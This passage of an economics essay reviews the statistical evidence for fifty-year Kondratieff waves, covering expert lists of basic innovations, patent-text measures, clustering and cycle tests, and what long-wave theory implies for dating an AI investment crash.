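Statisticians disagree about how many repetitions of a cycle are needed. Focacci cites recommendations of at least three, seven and ten, which for a fifty-year cycle means 150, 350 and 500 years of data. The world GDP record that begins in 1871 reached 150 years, the lowest of these thresholds, in 2020. It will reach 200 years in 2070, which by the rough rule above is enough to distinguish a fifty-year cycle from a forty-year one.

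Granger and Michio Hatanaka's recommendation, the middle one, would require about nineteen more decades of GDP data and about ten more decades of the English prices that Kondratieff followed from 1780. Van Ewijk similarly wrote in 1982 that only another one or two centuries of data would solve the problem. The extra data would help only if the cycle kept the same length, but Gallegati's price waves had already shortened from 57 years to 31.

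## Measuring basic innovations: expert lists and patents

Output and price records are too short to settle whether a fifty-year cycle exists, so some researchers have looked for one in its supposed cause, the arrival of basic innovations. No statistical office counts these, so researchers had to decide which innovations were basic and when each happened, and every later test depends on their choices.

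### The main lists

The German economist Gerhard Mensch began the modern work in 1975 with a book arguing that basic innovations cluster in depressions. He relied on a 1958 collection of case histories by John Jewkes, David Sawers and Richard Stillerman. Silverberg reports that the economists Clark, Freeman and Soete strongly criticized this choice. Jewkes and his colleagues had not tried to assemble a representative sample and were more interested in how people invent things than in when products reach the market. Mensch's selection from their cases also seemed somewhat arbitrary.

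In *Long Waves in World Industrial Production, Energy Consumption, Innovations, Inventions, and Patents*, Haustein and Neuwirth (1982) compiled a longer list of 182 items, including 90 that Mensch had used. They gave each item an invention date, usually that of the first major patent application, and an innovation date, usually that of first production or sale.

The Dutch economist Jaap van Duijn published a third list in 1983. He included products that created new industries, major new products in existing industries, new processes in existing industries, and new processes in basic sectors such as steel and oil refining. A researcher who thinks only new industries can start a long wave would leave out most of these categories.

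Kleinknecht (1987), in *Are there Schumpeterian Waves of Innovations?*, added all three lists together without removing repeats, so an innovation on all three counted three times. For 1800–1968 he counted 133 cases from Mensch, 158 from van Duijn and 170 from Haustein and Neuwirth. He reasoned that an innovation was more likely to be basic if several experts had chosen it, and that their individual biases would partly cancel out.

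The experts did not choose independently, however. Van Duijn and the Haustein–Neuwirth team worked separately, but both knew Mensch's list. Kleinknecht thought they must have examined it critically, because they left out some of its cases. But since Haustein and Neuwirth took over 90 of Mensch's items, an innovation on both their list and Mensch's may have been selected by only one expert.

### One series for 1764 to 1976

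In *Breaking the waves*, Silverberg and Verspagen (2003) merged van Duijn's list with Haustein and Neuwirth's to build the series that later researchers have used. They found only very weak evidence of clustering in it. De Groot and Franses (2005) explain in *Cycles in basic innovations* that each innovation counts once, even if it appears on both lists. If the lists give different dates, the merged series uses the earlier one. The series covers 213 years, with annual counts from zero to eight.

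Counting innovations more than once can make them look clustered even if they arrive independently. In a Poisson process, the variance of the yearly counts equals their mean. Suppose innovations arrive this way at an average of one a year, but a researcher counts each of them twice. The mean doubles to 2, while the variance quadruples to 4, so the counts vary more than they would in a Poisson process. Kleinknecht's repeats could have this effect.

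Merging lists can also miss matches, because compilers often describe the same innovation differently. Kleinknecht gives the example of the steamship, which one compiler might date from the first commercial success and another from the first Atlantic crossing. The earliest-date rule can change an innovation's date only if the innovation appears on both lists, so it treats well-known innovations differently from obscure ones.

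The trend that de Groot and Franses fitted to the merged series rises from about 0.3 innovations a year in the 1760s to about 2.8 in the 1970s. Some of this increase is surely real, but compilers working around 1980 also had much better records of the twentieth century than of the eighteenth.

### What counts as basic

There is no objective test of whether an innovation is basic. Haustein and Neuwirth's list includes the computer and the steam engine, but also the zip fastener, baking powder and Thonet furniture. If innovations come in a continuous range of sizes, as Silverberg suggests, any line between basic and ordinary ones is arbitrary. The economist Solomos Solomou objected that most of the listed innovations came from the United States, so a count of "world" innovation could just follow swings in the American economy.

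Haustein and Neuwirth did try to measure importance. They rated each item from 0 to 6 on its range of application (u) and again on its scientific and technical level (v), and calculated its weight as

w = e^(0.384(u + v)).

Weights therefore run from 1 to 100. Conveyor-belt production has a weight of about 46, the tractor 31 and the accounting machine 21. Haustein and Neuwirth admitted that innovations were often difficult to rate exactly. A one-point increase in both ratings more than doubles the weight.

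Silverberg and Verspagen dropped the weights because weights don't fit a Poisson count, so the zip fastener and the computer each add one to the merged series. A year with five minor innovations counts five times as much as a year with one that transformed every industry. De Groot and Franses consider this equal weighting an important weakness, because theories of long waves depend on a few innovations being large enough to affect the whole economy.

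The lists are especially unreliable for their last years, because it takes time to see which innovations matter. Kleinknecht found fewer basic innovations after 1962 but called this result very preliminary. Recent technologies can also get too much attention. In 1982, Haustein and Neuwirth gave separate entries to the integrated circuit, the microprocessor and the 16-bit microprocessor, which someone compiling a list today might treat as stages of one innovation.

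The merged series stops in 1976, so it leaves out the spread of personal computers, the web and the present AI boom. Anyone who uses it to place AI in a wave is extrapolating fifty years beyond its data.

### How one technology can have several dates

The items on Haustein and Neuwirth's list took an average of 30.2 years to get from invention to market, more than half of a supposed fifty-year wave. The delays varied widely, with a standard deviation of 26.1 years, so dating the innovations by invention instead of market introduction would rearrange them as well as move them earlier. The tractor would move back 24 years, from 1919 to 1895, and the accounting machine 72 years, from 1892 to 1820.

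Dates also depend on how broadly a technology is defined. The online appendix to *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* (Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2021) lists about 250 historically important patents, any of three of which could mark the start of the computer. The table shows the dates of these three patents alongside equivalent dates for modern AI.

| What the researcher looks for | Computer (year of patent) | Modern AI |
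|---|---|---|
| Earliest clear ancestor | 1889, Herman Hollerith's "computer" | 1958, Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, a simple neural network |
| First form of the modern design | 1954, George Stibitz's digital computer | 2017, the transformer, the design behind today's language models |
| Version for ordinary users | 1979, Apple's microcomputer with a video display | 2022, ChatGPT |

The three dates for the computer span 90 years. In the usual long-wave chronology, the first falls near the end of a downswing, the second in the post-war upswing and the third in the downswing that followed. The computer could therefore support or count against the theory that depressions cause basic innovations, depending on the date used.

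AI is just as hard to date by first commercial use, the usual definition of a basic innovation. Digital Equipment Corporation was using an AI program to configure customers' computer orders by 1980, and banks used neural networks to read cheques in the 1990s. OpenAI began selling access to its GPT-3 language model in 2020. The delay from invention to market, counted to 2020, was 3 years if the invention was the transformer and 62 years if it was the perceptron. Perez, who treats AI as part of the ICT revolution, would not give it a separate starting date.

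### Scoring patents by their text

Researchers can check the lists against patents, which patent offices record continuously and date by a fixed rule. Kleinknecht used R. Baker's 1976 collection of about 1,000 "breakthrough" patents for 363 items, mostly from the British Patent Office. He found waves in the patents for new products, but the patents for new processes followed a different pattern. Baker had also selected the items by judgment, so using his collection only partly avoided the problem with expert lists.

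Kelly and colleagues avoided expert selection by using a computer to compare the texts of more than nine million American patents. Their measure covers 1840–2010, and a patent counts as important if it differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Elias Howe's 1846 sewing-machine patent had no close predecessors, but sixteen closely related patents followed within five years. A randomly chosen patent for a petroleum-lamp cover had seven close predecessors and only five successors.

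To compare two patents, Kelly and colleagues give each word a weight that depends on how often it appears in the patent and how rare it was in earlier ones. The rarity part of the weight is

log(N/(1 + n)),

where N is the number of earlier patents and n is the number of those that contain the word. Looking only at earlier patents is important. Nikola Tesla's 1888 motor patent was among the first to use the phrase "alternating current". Thousands of later patents used it too, so a measure of rarity based on the whole record would treat Tesla's new phrase as commonplace.

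The similarity of two patents runs from 0, for no words in common, to 1, for the same words in the same proportions. A patent's importance is then

q = F/B,

where F is its total similarity to patents from the next ten years and B is its total similarity to patents from the previous five. Kelly and colleagues subtract the average score for each year, to allow for changes in language, and call the top 10 per cent of all patents breakthroughs. Their index is the number of breakthroughs each year divided by the American population.

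The index peaks in 1870–80, in 1920–35 and from 1985 to the end of the record. The leading fields were electricity and transport in the 1880s, electricity and chemicals between the wars, and computing and communications after 1980.

This method deals with the problem of equal weights fairly well. After the adjustment for year, Stibitz's computer patent scores higher than 99 per cent of all patents and the 1893 zip-fastener patent higher than only 53 per cent. But the method badly underrates Frank Whittle's jet engine, which ranks above only 31 per cent of patents, and Samuel Morse's code, which ranks above only 3 per cent. Kelly and colleagues warn that the ten-year window can undervalue innovations that take longer to have an effect, and that errors in scanned text lower a patent's similarity to others.

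The third peak is harder to interpret than the first two. Patents per person were roughly flat from 1870 to 1930, so more patenting can't explain the early peaks. But they rose steeply after 1980, and more patents usually mean more in the top 10 per cent. Kelly and colleagues also note that when firms start patenting more in a field, as they did in software, the field can look influential because many similar patents follow one another.

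The method is also of little use so far for judging the present AI boom. A patent filed in 2022 will not have a full ten-year score until 2032, and patent data exclude advances that companies keep secret or publish without patenting.

### Different measures, different waves

The choice of measure changes the history of innovation even when researchers use the same American patents.

| Measure | Pattern |
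|---|---|
| All patents per person | Flat from 1870 to 1930, lower until 1980, then a steep rise |
| Patents most cited in the next ten years | Almost nothing before the 1940s |
| Breakthroughs by text | Peaks in 1870–80, 1920–35 and from 1985 |

The citation results mostly reflect record-keeping, because the American patent office has recorded citations consistently only since 1947. Alexander Graham Bell's 1876 telephone patent received its first recorded citation in 1956. *Technological Innovation, Resource Allocation, and Growth*, by Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, instead values patents by how share prices respond to news about them. Its data cover 1926–2010, too short a period to contain two fifty-year waves, and include only companies with traded shares.

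The text-based patent peaks agree only loosely with the expert lists. Kleinknecht's calculations from Haustein and Neuwirth's list give 1.8 innovations a year for 1881–1901, 0.8 for 1901–27 and 1.4 for 1927–62. Both sources show a lull early in the twentieth century, but the patent peaks begin earlier, as expected if inventors patent their ideas years before selling them. But allowing for this delay makes it easy to match almost any patent peak with a later peak in innovation, so the agreement is weak evidence that both sources measure the same wave.

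Newer work supports the second peak. *Inventing Modern Invention* (2024), which links American patents to census records and surveys of industrial laboratories, finds that inventions combining technologies in radically new ways rose sharply in the 1920s. It connects this rise to a change in how Americans organized invention. If that explanation is right, the 1920s peak may have resulted from a single historical change rather than a cycle.

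Korotayev and Zinkina (2011) argued in *Kondratieff Waves in Global Invention Activity (1900–2008)* that Kondratieff's waves appear in the number of patents granted worldwide per million people. Their data cover 109 years, enough for about two waves.

Ivanova and Leydesdorff (2015), in *Knowledge-generating Efficiency in Innovation Systems*, found a poorer match in American patents per million people since 1840. They divided the record at 1945, 1980 and 2006, which gives completed periods of 105, 35 and 26 years. The first period combines the second and third Kondratieff waves, but the 1980 break is near the start of the fifth. Ivanova and Leydesdorff say the two sets of cycles partly coincide. They attribute the breaks to changes in how universities, companies and governments work together. However, they chose the dates from the shape of the graph, so the breaks are not evidence for that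 explanation.

Two forecasts from the 1980s are a harder test. Haustein and Neuwirth expected microelectronics and telecommunications to produce a wave of innovation that might peak in 1985. Kleinknecht predicted an upsurge of radical innovations in the 1980s and 1990s. Innovation did rise in the text-based index, as both forecasts predicted, although microelectronics was already an obvious candidate for a new wave by then. But the wave in that index only began in 1985, and it was still going 25 years later.

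## Do basic innovations arrive in clusters, and on a schedule?

Researchers compiled lists of basic innovations largely to settle an argument about timing. Mensch thought depressions cause basic innovations, while his critics placed them in the recovery that follows. In later statistical work, basic innovations clustered somewhat, but mostly in ways that would not produce a fifty-year wave.

### Depression or recovery?

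According to Mensch's explanation, known as the depression-trigger hypothesis, firms in a young industry earn good profits by improving their products, so they have little reason to gamble on untried inventions. Eventually the market fills up and worthwhile improvements run out. Firms then defend their market shares with what Mensch called pseudo-innovations, and profits fall. In the depression that follows, investors turn to radical projects because the old lines of business offer them nothing better. Several basic innovations reach the market at about the same time, imitators follow, and growth resumes.

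Silverberg reports Mensch's finding that inventions were spread more randomly over time than innovations. If inventors work at a fairly even pace but their inventions reach the market in bunches, something in the economy is probably holding them back and then releasing them.

The hypothesis seems to conflict with the American economist Jacob Schmookler's 1966 argument that innovation follows demand and so increases when sales are growing. Silverberg suggests that both could be right, because Schmookler used patents, which mostly protect small improvements, while Mensch was concerned with radical innovations. Firms could respond to good times by improving what they already sell and to bad times by trying something new.

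Clark, Freeman and Soete disagreed with Mensch in 1981. According to de Groot and Franses, the three found much weaker clustering, spread over the whole wave but strongest early in the upswing. They also thought that when an innovation was introduced mattered less than when it began to spread, which could be many years later. Van Duijn went further and expected basic innovations to occur continuously, with no fixed link to the phases of the wave.

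The disagreement affects what a forecaster should expect from a depression. In Mensch's view, a depression leads to the next boom by making firms desperate enough to innovate. If innovations come mainly in the upswing, a depression could last until something else started the recovery.

Kleinknecht's counts supported Mensch, but in 1986 Solomou rejected the idea that innovation clusters follow the long wave. Both men divided the record into periods, usually based on a chronology of long waves with a delay added, and compared the number of innovations in each. Silverberg considers both sets of tests invalid because they used the wrong probability model and because of how the two men chose the periods.

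### What chance alone would produce

The right model of chance for this question is a Poisson process. If innovations arrive independently at an average of μ per period, the probability of exactly k in a period is

P(k) = e^(−μ) μ^k / k!

If innovations occur independently at an average of ten a decade, about one decade in 21 will have 16 or more by chance. Silverberg and Verspagen's merged series covers 21 decades, so at that rate it would have a 65 per cent probability of including at least one such decade.

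Kleinknecht and Solomou used tests designed for normally distributed data, which follow a symmetrical bell curve. If innovations arrive at random and average one a year, the chance of 16 or more in a decade is 5 per cent. A bell curve with the same mean and variance puts it at 3 per cent, which makes a chance cluster look more significant than it is. The fit is worse for single years, where the bell curve gives a 16 per cent chance of fewer than zero innovations. Because the error exaggerates clusters, it casts more doubt on Kleinknecht's evidence for them than on Solomou's failure to find any.

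The choice of periods affects both. A researcher who picks the busiest decade in a random record and then tests whether it is unusually busy will often find that it is. Taking the periods from a wave chronology is less obviously biased, but the researcher can still adjust the delay until the busy years fall in the predicted periods. Fixed boundaries can also hide a real cluster by splitting it between two periods, so Solomou could have missed one.

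The rising number of innovations also makes it hard to compare periods. If the rate grows by 1 per cent a year, a period centred 25 years after another will have 28 per cent more innovations even without a wave. A depression will therefore seem rich in innovations when compared with the period before it and poor in them when compared with the period after.

Mensch used a runs test, which does not assume a bell curve and checks whether a series switches between high and low values as often as a random one would. Clustering reduces the number of switches, but so does a rising trend, because most early years are low and most late years are high. Silverberg credits a largely overlooked 1974 paper by Devendra Sahal, published before Mensch's book, with better methods than most of the later studies. Its data covered too short a period to show much about long waves.

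### How much clustering the counts contain

Silverberg and Lehnert tested several innovation series against a Poisson process in 1993. They found a clear upward trend, with the arrival rate growing by 0.5 to 1 per cent a year, depending on the series. At those rates it doubles every 70 to 140 years.

The upward trend explains much of the apparent clustering. If innovations arrived independently, but at a rate that climbed steadily from 0.3 to 2.8 a year over 213 years, as it roughly does in the merged series, the yearly counts would have a mean of about 1.1 and a variance of about 1.6. A Poisson process with a constant rate and the same mean would have a variance of only 1.1. Silverberg and Lehnert found that removing the trend greatly reduced this excess variance (overdispersion), but a statistically significant amount remained.

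A negative binomial model can describe what remains. It assumes that the rate itself moves up and down at random around the trend, which gives the counts a variance of

μ + αμ².

If α is zero, the model reduces to a Poisson process. With a mean of ten innovations a decade, raising α from zero to 0.1 doubles the variance from 10 to 20, and about one decade in nine then has 16 or more innovations.

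Silverberg and Verspagen compared the two models on the merged series in 2003. They used Poisson regression, which relates the logarithm of the expected count to time. Their preferred trend had the form

ln μ = a + bt + ct²,

where t is time and the last term lets the growth rate itself change. With this trend, the negative binomial model fitted significantly better than a Poisson model, even when they gave the Poisson model a more complicated trend. The overdispersion was therefore not just the result of drawing the trend too simply.

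They also defined clustering in several precise ways, some more demanding than others, and tested them separately:

| Form of clustering | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Overdispersion | There are more very busy and very quiet years than a Poisson process would produce | Found |
| Persistence | A busy year makes further busy years more likely, for instance because one innovation leads to others | Not found |
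| Periodicity | Busy times return at a regular interval | Not found |

The evidence supported only overdispersion, the weakest form of clustering. Silverberg and Verspagen concluded that writers who attribute long waves to clusters of innovations "have stretched the statistical evidence too far".

A long wave requires decades with many innovations followed by decades with few. Overdispersion without persistence gives little support for that pattern, because it mostly averages out over time. With a mean of one innovation a year and an α of 0.2, the variance in a single year rises from 1 to 1.2. Over ten independent years it rises from 10 to 12, so the standard deviation of the decade's total increases only from 3.2 to 3.5.

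Some of the overdispersion may also come from how the lists were compiled. Splitting one development into several entries, as Haustein and Neuwirth did with microelectronics, creates a cluster even if developments arrive independently.

The negative results do not rule out a small wave. The merged series contains roughly 235 innovations. By a rough calculation, a test on that many would detect a wave of known length about four times in five if its peak years had 1.8 times as many innovations as its trough years. The test could easily miss a wave half that size.

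Silverberg and Verspagen, in *A Percolation Model of Innovation in Complex Technology*, showed how clusters could form without a long wave. Percolation theory studies how separate points link into connected paths. In such a model, a technology becomes usable once a chain of discoveries connects it to existing practice. A single discovery can complete the chain for several technologies, which then become usable together. Silverberg reports that the model's clustering is strongest for the most radical innovations. This would explain why counts of ordinary patents are fairly smooth while counts of basic innovations are erratic.

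Some supporters of long waves use "clustering" in a different sense. *K-Waves, Technological Clustering, and Some of Its Implications* proposes treating technological clustering as the main cause of the waves "until or unless we find otherwise". It borrows a definition of a cluster as a set of interrelated technological and organizational innovations. Counting innovations per year can't test whether they are interrelated, because closely related railway innovations could be spread over sixty years. But such a cluster need not begin or end at any particular time, so a forecaster couldn't use it to date the next wave.

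### Five cycles in the same series

De Groot and Franses analysed the same merged series two years after Silverberg and Verspagen and reported five cycles in it, of 5, 13, 24, 34 and 61 years. They also assumed Poisson counts, but added regular waves to the trend:

ln μ = a + bt + Σ [g sin(2πt/C) + h cos(2πt/C)].

C is the length of a cycle in years, and the sum runs over all the cycles in the model. Each cycle has its own g and h, which set its size and the dates of its peaks. The estimate of b was 0.0105, so the trend rises by about 1 per cent a year.

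De Groot and Franses chose the cycle lengths by running 66 regressions, one for each length from 1 to 66 years. Each regression included the trend and a single cycle. The fit was best around the five lengths they reported. They then put all five cycles into one model and tested each for statistical significance. The last column of the table below shows their p-values multiplied by 66, a simple and rather strict correction for having tried 66 lengths.

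| Cycle length | Reported p-value | p-value after allowing for 66 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.0082 | 0.54 |
| 13 years | 0.112 | 1 |
| 24 years | 0.0046 | 0.30 |
| 34 years | 0.341 | 1 |
| 61 years | 0.0001 | 0.007 |

The 13-year and 34-year cycles are not significant even before the correction. The correction matters for the other cycles because, if the series contained no cycles at all, about three of the 66 lengths tested would still pass the usual 5 per cent test on average.

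De Groot and Franses (2006), in *Stability through Cycles*, acknowledged a version of this problem. Their tests treated each cycle length as known in advance, although they had estimated it from the same data, and they left a solution to later work. Franses, de Groot and Legerstee (2009), in *Testing for harmonic regressors*, provided one by publishing separate critical values for this situation. As Franses (2009) reports them in *Testing Changing Harmonic Regressors*, the test statistic has to exceed 8.90 for significance at the 5 per cent level, compared with 5.99 in the standard table.

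The choice of table can change a result. Franses found a 12-year cycle in Dutch GDP growth with a test statistic of 8.20, which is clearly significant by the standard table but significant only at the 10 per cent level by the new one. The single figure of 12 years was also misleading, because a model that allowed the cycle's length to change gave about 3 years before 1975 and about 11 years afterwards.

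Converted to the same scale, the p-values for the innovation cycles correspond to test statistics of about 9.6 for the 5-year cycle, 10.8 for the 24-year cycle and 18.4 for the 61-year cycle. All three would pass the new 5 per cent threshold. But the threshold was calculated for ordinary regressions, not counts, and may be too lenient for a search through 66 cycle lengths. Only the 61-year cycle passes under both corrections, so it deserves to be taken seriously.

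The result is still less secure than its p-value suggests, because the model assumes Poisson counts and Silverberg and Verspagen had found overdispersion. If the real variance were 30 per cent above the mean, the test statistic would fall from 18.4 to 14.2, and the p-value, after allowing for 66 trials, would be 0.055, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The cycle's last trough, in 1971, also falls in the years when the lists are least reliable.

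The length is uncertain too. A 61-year wave fits three and a half times into the 213-year record. As a rough rule, two waves can be told apart only if they differ by at least one full cycle over the record, so the record is too short to distinguish a 61-year wave from any other between about 47 and 86 years long. That range includes Kondratieff's fifty years. Other researchers found innovation cycles of different lengths. De Groot and Franses list cycles of 9 years from Kuczynski, 20, 32 and 40 years from Haustein and Neuwirth, and 54 years from Marchetti.

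De Groot and Franses also took their results to confirm that basic innovations cluster, because the sum of their five waves has runs of high and low years. But any sum of slow waves has such runs, so they follow from the model and are not a separate test of clustering.

### The authors' later searches

In the 2006 paper, De Groot and Franses applied the same method to 33 economic series from the United States, Britain and the Netherlands, and to seven other series, including the innovation counts. They found 90 cycles, which fell into groups averaging about 10, 28, 58 and 92 years. They argue that economies are more stable when their cycles rarely peak or bottom out together. They also note that the group averages are close to Fibonacci numbers (8, 13, 21, 34, 55, 89), each of which is the sum of the two before it.

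The individual results give less support to the idea that innovations drive a long wave in growth. The long cycles are mostly in interest rates, population and employment. The longest cycle in national output was 19.7 years in the United States, 14.0 in Britain and 13.1 in the Netherlands. De Groot and Franses measured output by its growth rate, which makes slow waves harder to detect, so the absence of a sixty-year cycle is only moderate evidence against one.

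*Common socio-economic cycle periods* (de Groot and Franses, 2012) combines the cycle lengths that other researchers had reported and finds a common set across most variables. The lengths came from the literature on Kondratieff waves, where researchers often looked for cycles of about fifty years. Agreement among such studies is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the researchers had started without a length in mind.

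De Groot, Segers and Prins (2021), in *Disentangling the enigma of multi-structured economic cycles*, were more careful about false cycles. They created an artificial series from three regular waves and random noise, then made the noise stronger in the first half. Spectral analysis then showed a clear peak at a frequency that none of the three waves had. After correcting for similar changes in volatility in the GDP growth of 25 rich countries, they found between two and five cycles in each country. The most common lengths were 5 to 6 years and 9 to 10 years, much closer to ordinary business cycles than to a long wave.

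### A cycle that slips against the long wave

If basic innovations drive long waves, innovation should peak at about the same point in every wave. De Groot and Franses compared the combined movement of their five cycles with a standard chronology of Kondratieff waves and found that the relationship between the two reversed.

| Kondratieff trough | Turning point in the five cycles combined | Nearest turning point in the 61-year cycle alone |
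|---|---|---|
| 1790 | Trough, 1779–1802 | Trough, 1788 |
| 1848 | Trough, 1851–53 | Trough, 1849 |
| 1893 | Peak, 1883–86 | Peak, 1880 |
| 1940 | Peak, 1934–36 | Peak, 1941 |

Innovation was low when the economy was at the bottom of a wave until about 1850, contrary to Mensch's prediction, but high from the 1880s, as he predicted. De Groot and Franses found the reversal surprising and wrote that they had too little data to say which pattern would continue.

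A simple explanation is that the two cycles have different lengths. The Kondratieff troughs in the table are 50 years apart on average, so a 61-year cycle falls another 11 years behind with each wave. After nearly three waves it is half a cycle out of step, and its peaks fall at the points in the Kondratieff wave where its troughs used to fall. This can happen without any change in how firms respond to depressions. But if the cycles drift like this, one is unlikely to cause the other unless the delay between them kept changing.

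### Extending the cycle to the AI boom

De Groot and Franses used data ending in 1976 and did not forecast this century. Adding 61 years to the last peak (1941) and the last trough (1971) gives a peak in about 2002 and a trough in about 2032. On this extrapolation, basic innovations should have become less frequent, relative to their rising trend, throughout the recent AI boom. The transformer appeared in 2017, halfway from the peak to the trough, and ChatGPT in 2022, two-thirds of the way.

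The cycle concerns the number of basic innovations, not the importance of any one of them, so this does not refute it. AI might count as one entry on a future list, or as an extension of computing that isn't listed separately. But anyone who uses the cycle to explain the AI boom has to explain why the boom came during a predicted decline in innovation.

Projecting the other cycles forward gives different results. The 34-year cycle peaked in 1954, so it would have peaked again in 1988 and 2022, the year ChatGPT was released. The 24-year cycle would have reached a trough in about 2020. The 34-year cycle therefore best matches the rise of AI, but it has the weakest statistical support of the five.

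Small errors in cycle length also add up. Two cycles after the 1880 peak is 2002 if each cycle lasts 61 years, 1990 if each lasts 55 and 2014 if each lasts 67. De Groot and Franses fixed the cycle lengths before estimating the final model, so they could not give margins of error for those lengths.

The text-based patent index fits the extrapolated peak fairly well, since its latest peak ran from 1985 to at least 2010. Its earlier peaks, in 1870–80 and 1920–35, also came shortly before or around the peaks of the 61-year cycle. But the general rise in patenting after 1980 probably explains part of the index's latest peak.

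Silverberg (2005), in *When is a Wave a Wave?*, wrote that researchers still did not agree that any particular cycle length stood out. He found this disappointing, partly because a well-defined cycle would have given them a plausible way to forecast.

### From innovation to productivity

Even if innovations arrived on a reliable schedule, forecasters could not tell from it when the economy would benefit. In Silverberg and Lehnert's simulations, productivity growth lagged innovation by 20 to 30 years because new technologies spread slowly.

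Silverberg applied this to the economist Robert Solow's puzzle of why productivity growth fell in the 1970s and 1980s while computers and microelectronics spread. The economic historian Paul David pointed out that electricity had also taken decades to raise measured productivity, and expected computers to do the same. Silverberg thought the faster productivity growth of the 1990s had perhaps proved David right. The example supports a long delay but not the exact figure of 20 to 30 years, which comes from a model.

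A delay of this length makes it harder to fit innovation clusters into a fifty-year wave. Growth in such a wave would be fastest about 12 years after the trough, in the middle of the upswing. To cause that growth 20 to 30 years later, innovations would have to cluster 8 to 18 years before the trough, around the middle of the downswing. Mensch placed them at the end of the downswing, which would put the fastest growth near the end of the next upswing. Clark, Freeman and Soete thought they came early in the upswing, in which case most of the benefit would arrive during the following downswing.

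Delays alone don't produce a repeating fifty-year cycle, because the last step must also start the first one again. Haustein and Neuwirth's items took about 30 years to get from invention to market, and another 20 to 30 years would bring the total to 50 or 60. For the sequence to repeat, faster productivity growth would then have to set off a new burst of inventions, but in Silverberg and Lehnert's basic model the influence runs only from innovation to the economy.

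For AI, the delay mainly affects how to interpret productivity figures. If language models followed the pattern in the simulations, their largest effect on productivity growth would come between 2040 and 2050, 20 to 30 years after OpenAI first sold access to GPT-3. In that case, weak growth in the 2020s would not be evidence that AI is unimportant, and strong growth might be due more to older technologies such as the internet and mobile phones.

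The delay could also be shorter for AI. Silverberg reports that Reiner Franke combined Silverberg and Lehnert's model with a similar one and found that the length of the simulated cycles depended on how long each innovation's capital equipment lasted. Firms replace servers much sooner than railways or power stations, and many can use AI through computers they already own. But firms may still need years to reorganize their work around AI, as factories did with electric motors.

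## Can a position in a wave date an AI bust?

Anyone who wants to date an AI bust from a long wave first has to decide where in a wave AI belongs. Writers who accept the same theory, and often rely on the same book by Perez, disagree about this. Depending on which of them is right, the major crash has already happened, is a few years away, or may not come until the middle of the century.

### Three places for AI

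Perez treats AI as a late part of the computing revolution that began in 1971. The investor Jerry Neumann agrees in a 2025 essay for the investing magazine Colossus. He compares AI with the container ship, which appeared in 1956, late in the age of mass production. Containers changed world trade, but their advantages were so obvious that every large shipping line entered the business once it looked workable, around 1965. Capacity exceeded demand for years, a price war followed, and the lines merged or formed cartels. Neumann found only two people who clearly got rich from container shipping itself. Most of the gains went to companies that used it, such as IKEA.

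Neumann contrasts this with the personal computer, which established manufacturers ignored and *The New York Times* mentioned only four times in 1976. He would change his mind about AI if ordinary people could build and train language models on a laptop, because thousands of them could then experiment without anyone's permission. This test may be too strict, because Perez starts her third revolution with Carnegie's steel plant, which no hobbyist could have built.

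If Perez and Neumann are right, the theory does not predict another major crash. AI investors could still lose a lot of money, as many investors in container shipping did.

Others think that AI has started a sixth revolution. Burnett, in *Understanding Technological Revolutions*, calls it "the technological core of a new surge". In January 2026, the technology analyst Bajarin wrote in *The AI Bubble Question* that if AI is a new wave, a major crash is likely and perhaps two to five years away (2028 to 2031). If AI belongs to the computing revolution, he wrote, that revolution's crash already happened, in 2000 and again in 2008.

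Bajarin expects falling prices and mergers more than a sudden collapse, even if AI is a new wave. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta were paying for most of the construction from their own profits, so nervous lenders could not force them to stop. This argument depends on how companies finance the boom, which can change. When Labia warned of a crash nine months later, record borrowing was one of the signs.

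A third group expects the most important technologies of the sixth wave to arrive later. Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev (2023), in *The Sixth K-Wave in the Light of Cybernetic Revolution, and Global Aging*, date the wave from 2020 to the 2060s or 2070s, with an upswing until about 2050. They expect its technological breakthrough to begin in medicine in the 2030s or 2040s, because ageing populations will need more care and longer working lives. They list the field that includes AI alongside biotechnology, nanotechnology, robotics and 3D printing. Grinin, Grinin and Grinin (2024), in *The Evolution of Artificial Intelligence*, thought it unclear whether ChatGPT was a revolution or "just another leap in information technology". They attributed much of the rise in technology shares to publicity.

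| Where AI belongs | Who proposes it | What follows for a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Late in the computing revolution | Perez, Colossus | The major crash has already happened, and the theory gives no date for another |
| In a sixth revolution that has begun | Burnett, one of Bajarin's scenarios | A major crash lies ahead, between 2028 and 2031 in Bajarin's scenario |
| In a sixth wave whose main breakthrough is still to come | Grinin and colleagues | The long upswing lasts until about 2050, so a crash before then would not mark its end |

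A new technological revolution is hard to recognize as it starts. In 2021, a year before ChatGPT, Ben Thompson of Stratechery called cryptocurrency the most obvious candidate for the next one. He suspected that its installation period, if it had begun, was far from over.

### What Perez's dates imply

Perez (2009), in *Technological roots and structural implications of the double bubble*, dates the major crashes to 1793, 1847, 1890–93, 1929, and 2000 together with 2007–08. She does not use their spacing to predict the next crash. The calculations that follow are not hers, but they use her dates, with 1893 for the third crash and 2000 for the fifth.

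The crashes are 54, 46, 36 and 71 years apart. The mean is 51.75 years, which puts the next crash in about 2052. The standard deviation is 14.8 years, so a 95 per cent prediction interval for the next gap is

51.75 ± 3.18 × 14.8 × √(1 + 1/4),

or 51.75 ± 52.6 years. The multiplier is 3.18 rather than the more familiar 1.96 because four gaps give only a rough estimate of how much gaps vary. The formula assumes that the gaps are independent and follow the same bell curve. It puts the next crash between 1999 and 2104. The lower limit is a year before the last crash, which is impossible and shows how little four gaps can tell a forecaster.

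Using 1890 for the third crash hardly changes the result, because the mean depends only on the first and last dates. Using 2008 for the fifth crash moves the central estimate to 2062 and widens the interval to 1996–2127.

The method would also have done badly on past crashes. A forecaster who added the average gap so far to the date of the previous crash would have predicted 1901 for the crash of 1893, 1943 for the crash of 1929, and 1974 for the crash of 2000. The errors grew from 8 years to 14 and then 26, even though the forecaster had more data each time.

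Perez's initiating events seem to fit AI much better, but they would also fit almost any technology of the past fifty years. They came in 1771, 1829, 1875, 1908 and 1971, an average of 50 years apart, so the next would be due in 2021, and ChatGPT appeared in 2022. However, the 95 per cent interval for the next event runs from 1973 to 2069.

The 2021 date is also for the start of a revolution, not a crash. Perez describes the major bubble as the climax of "twenty or thirty years of market experimentation". The five crashes came 22, 18, 18, 21 and 29 years after the initiating events, an average of 21.6 years. At that average, the crash would come in about 2034 if a sixth revolution began in 2012, when a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, or in about 2044 if it began with ChatGPT in 2022.

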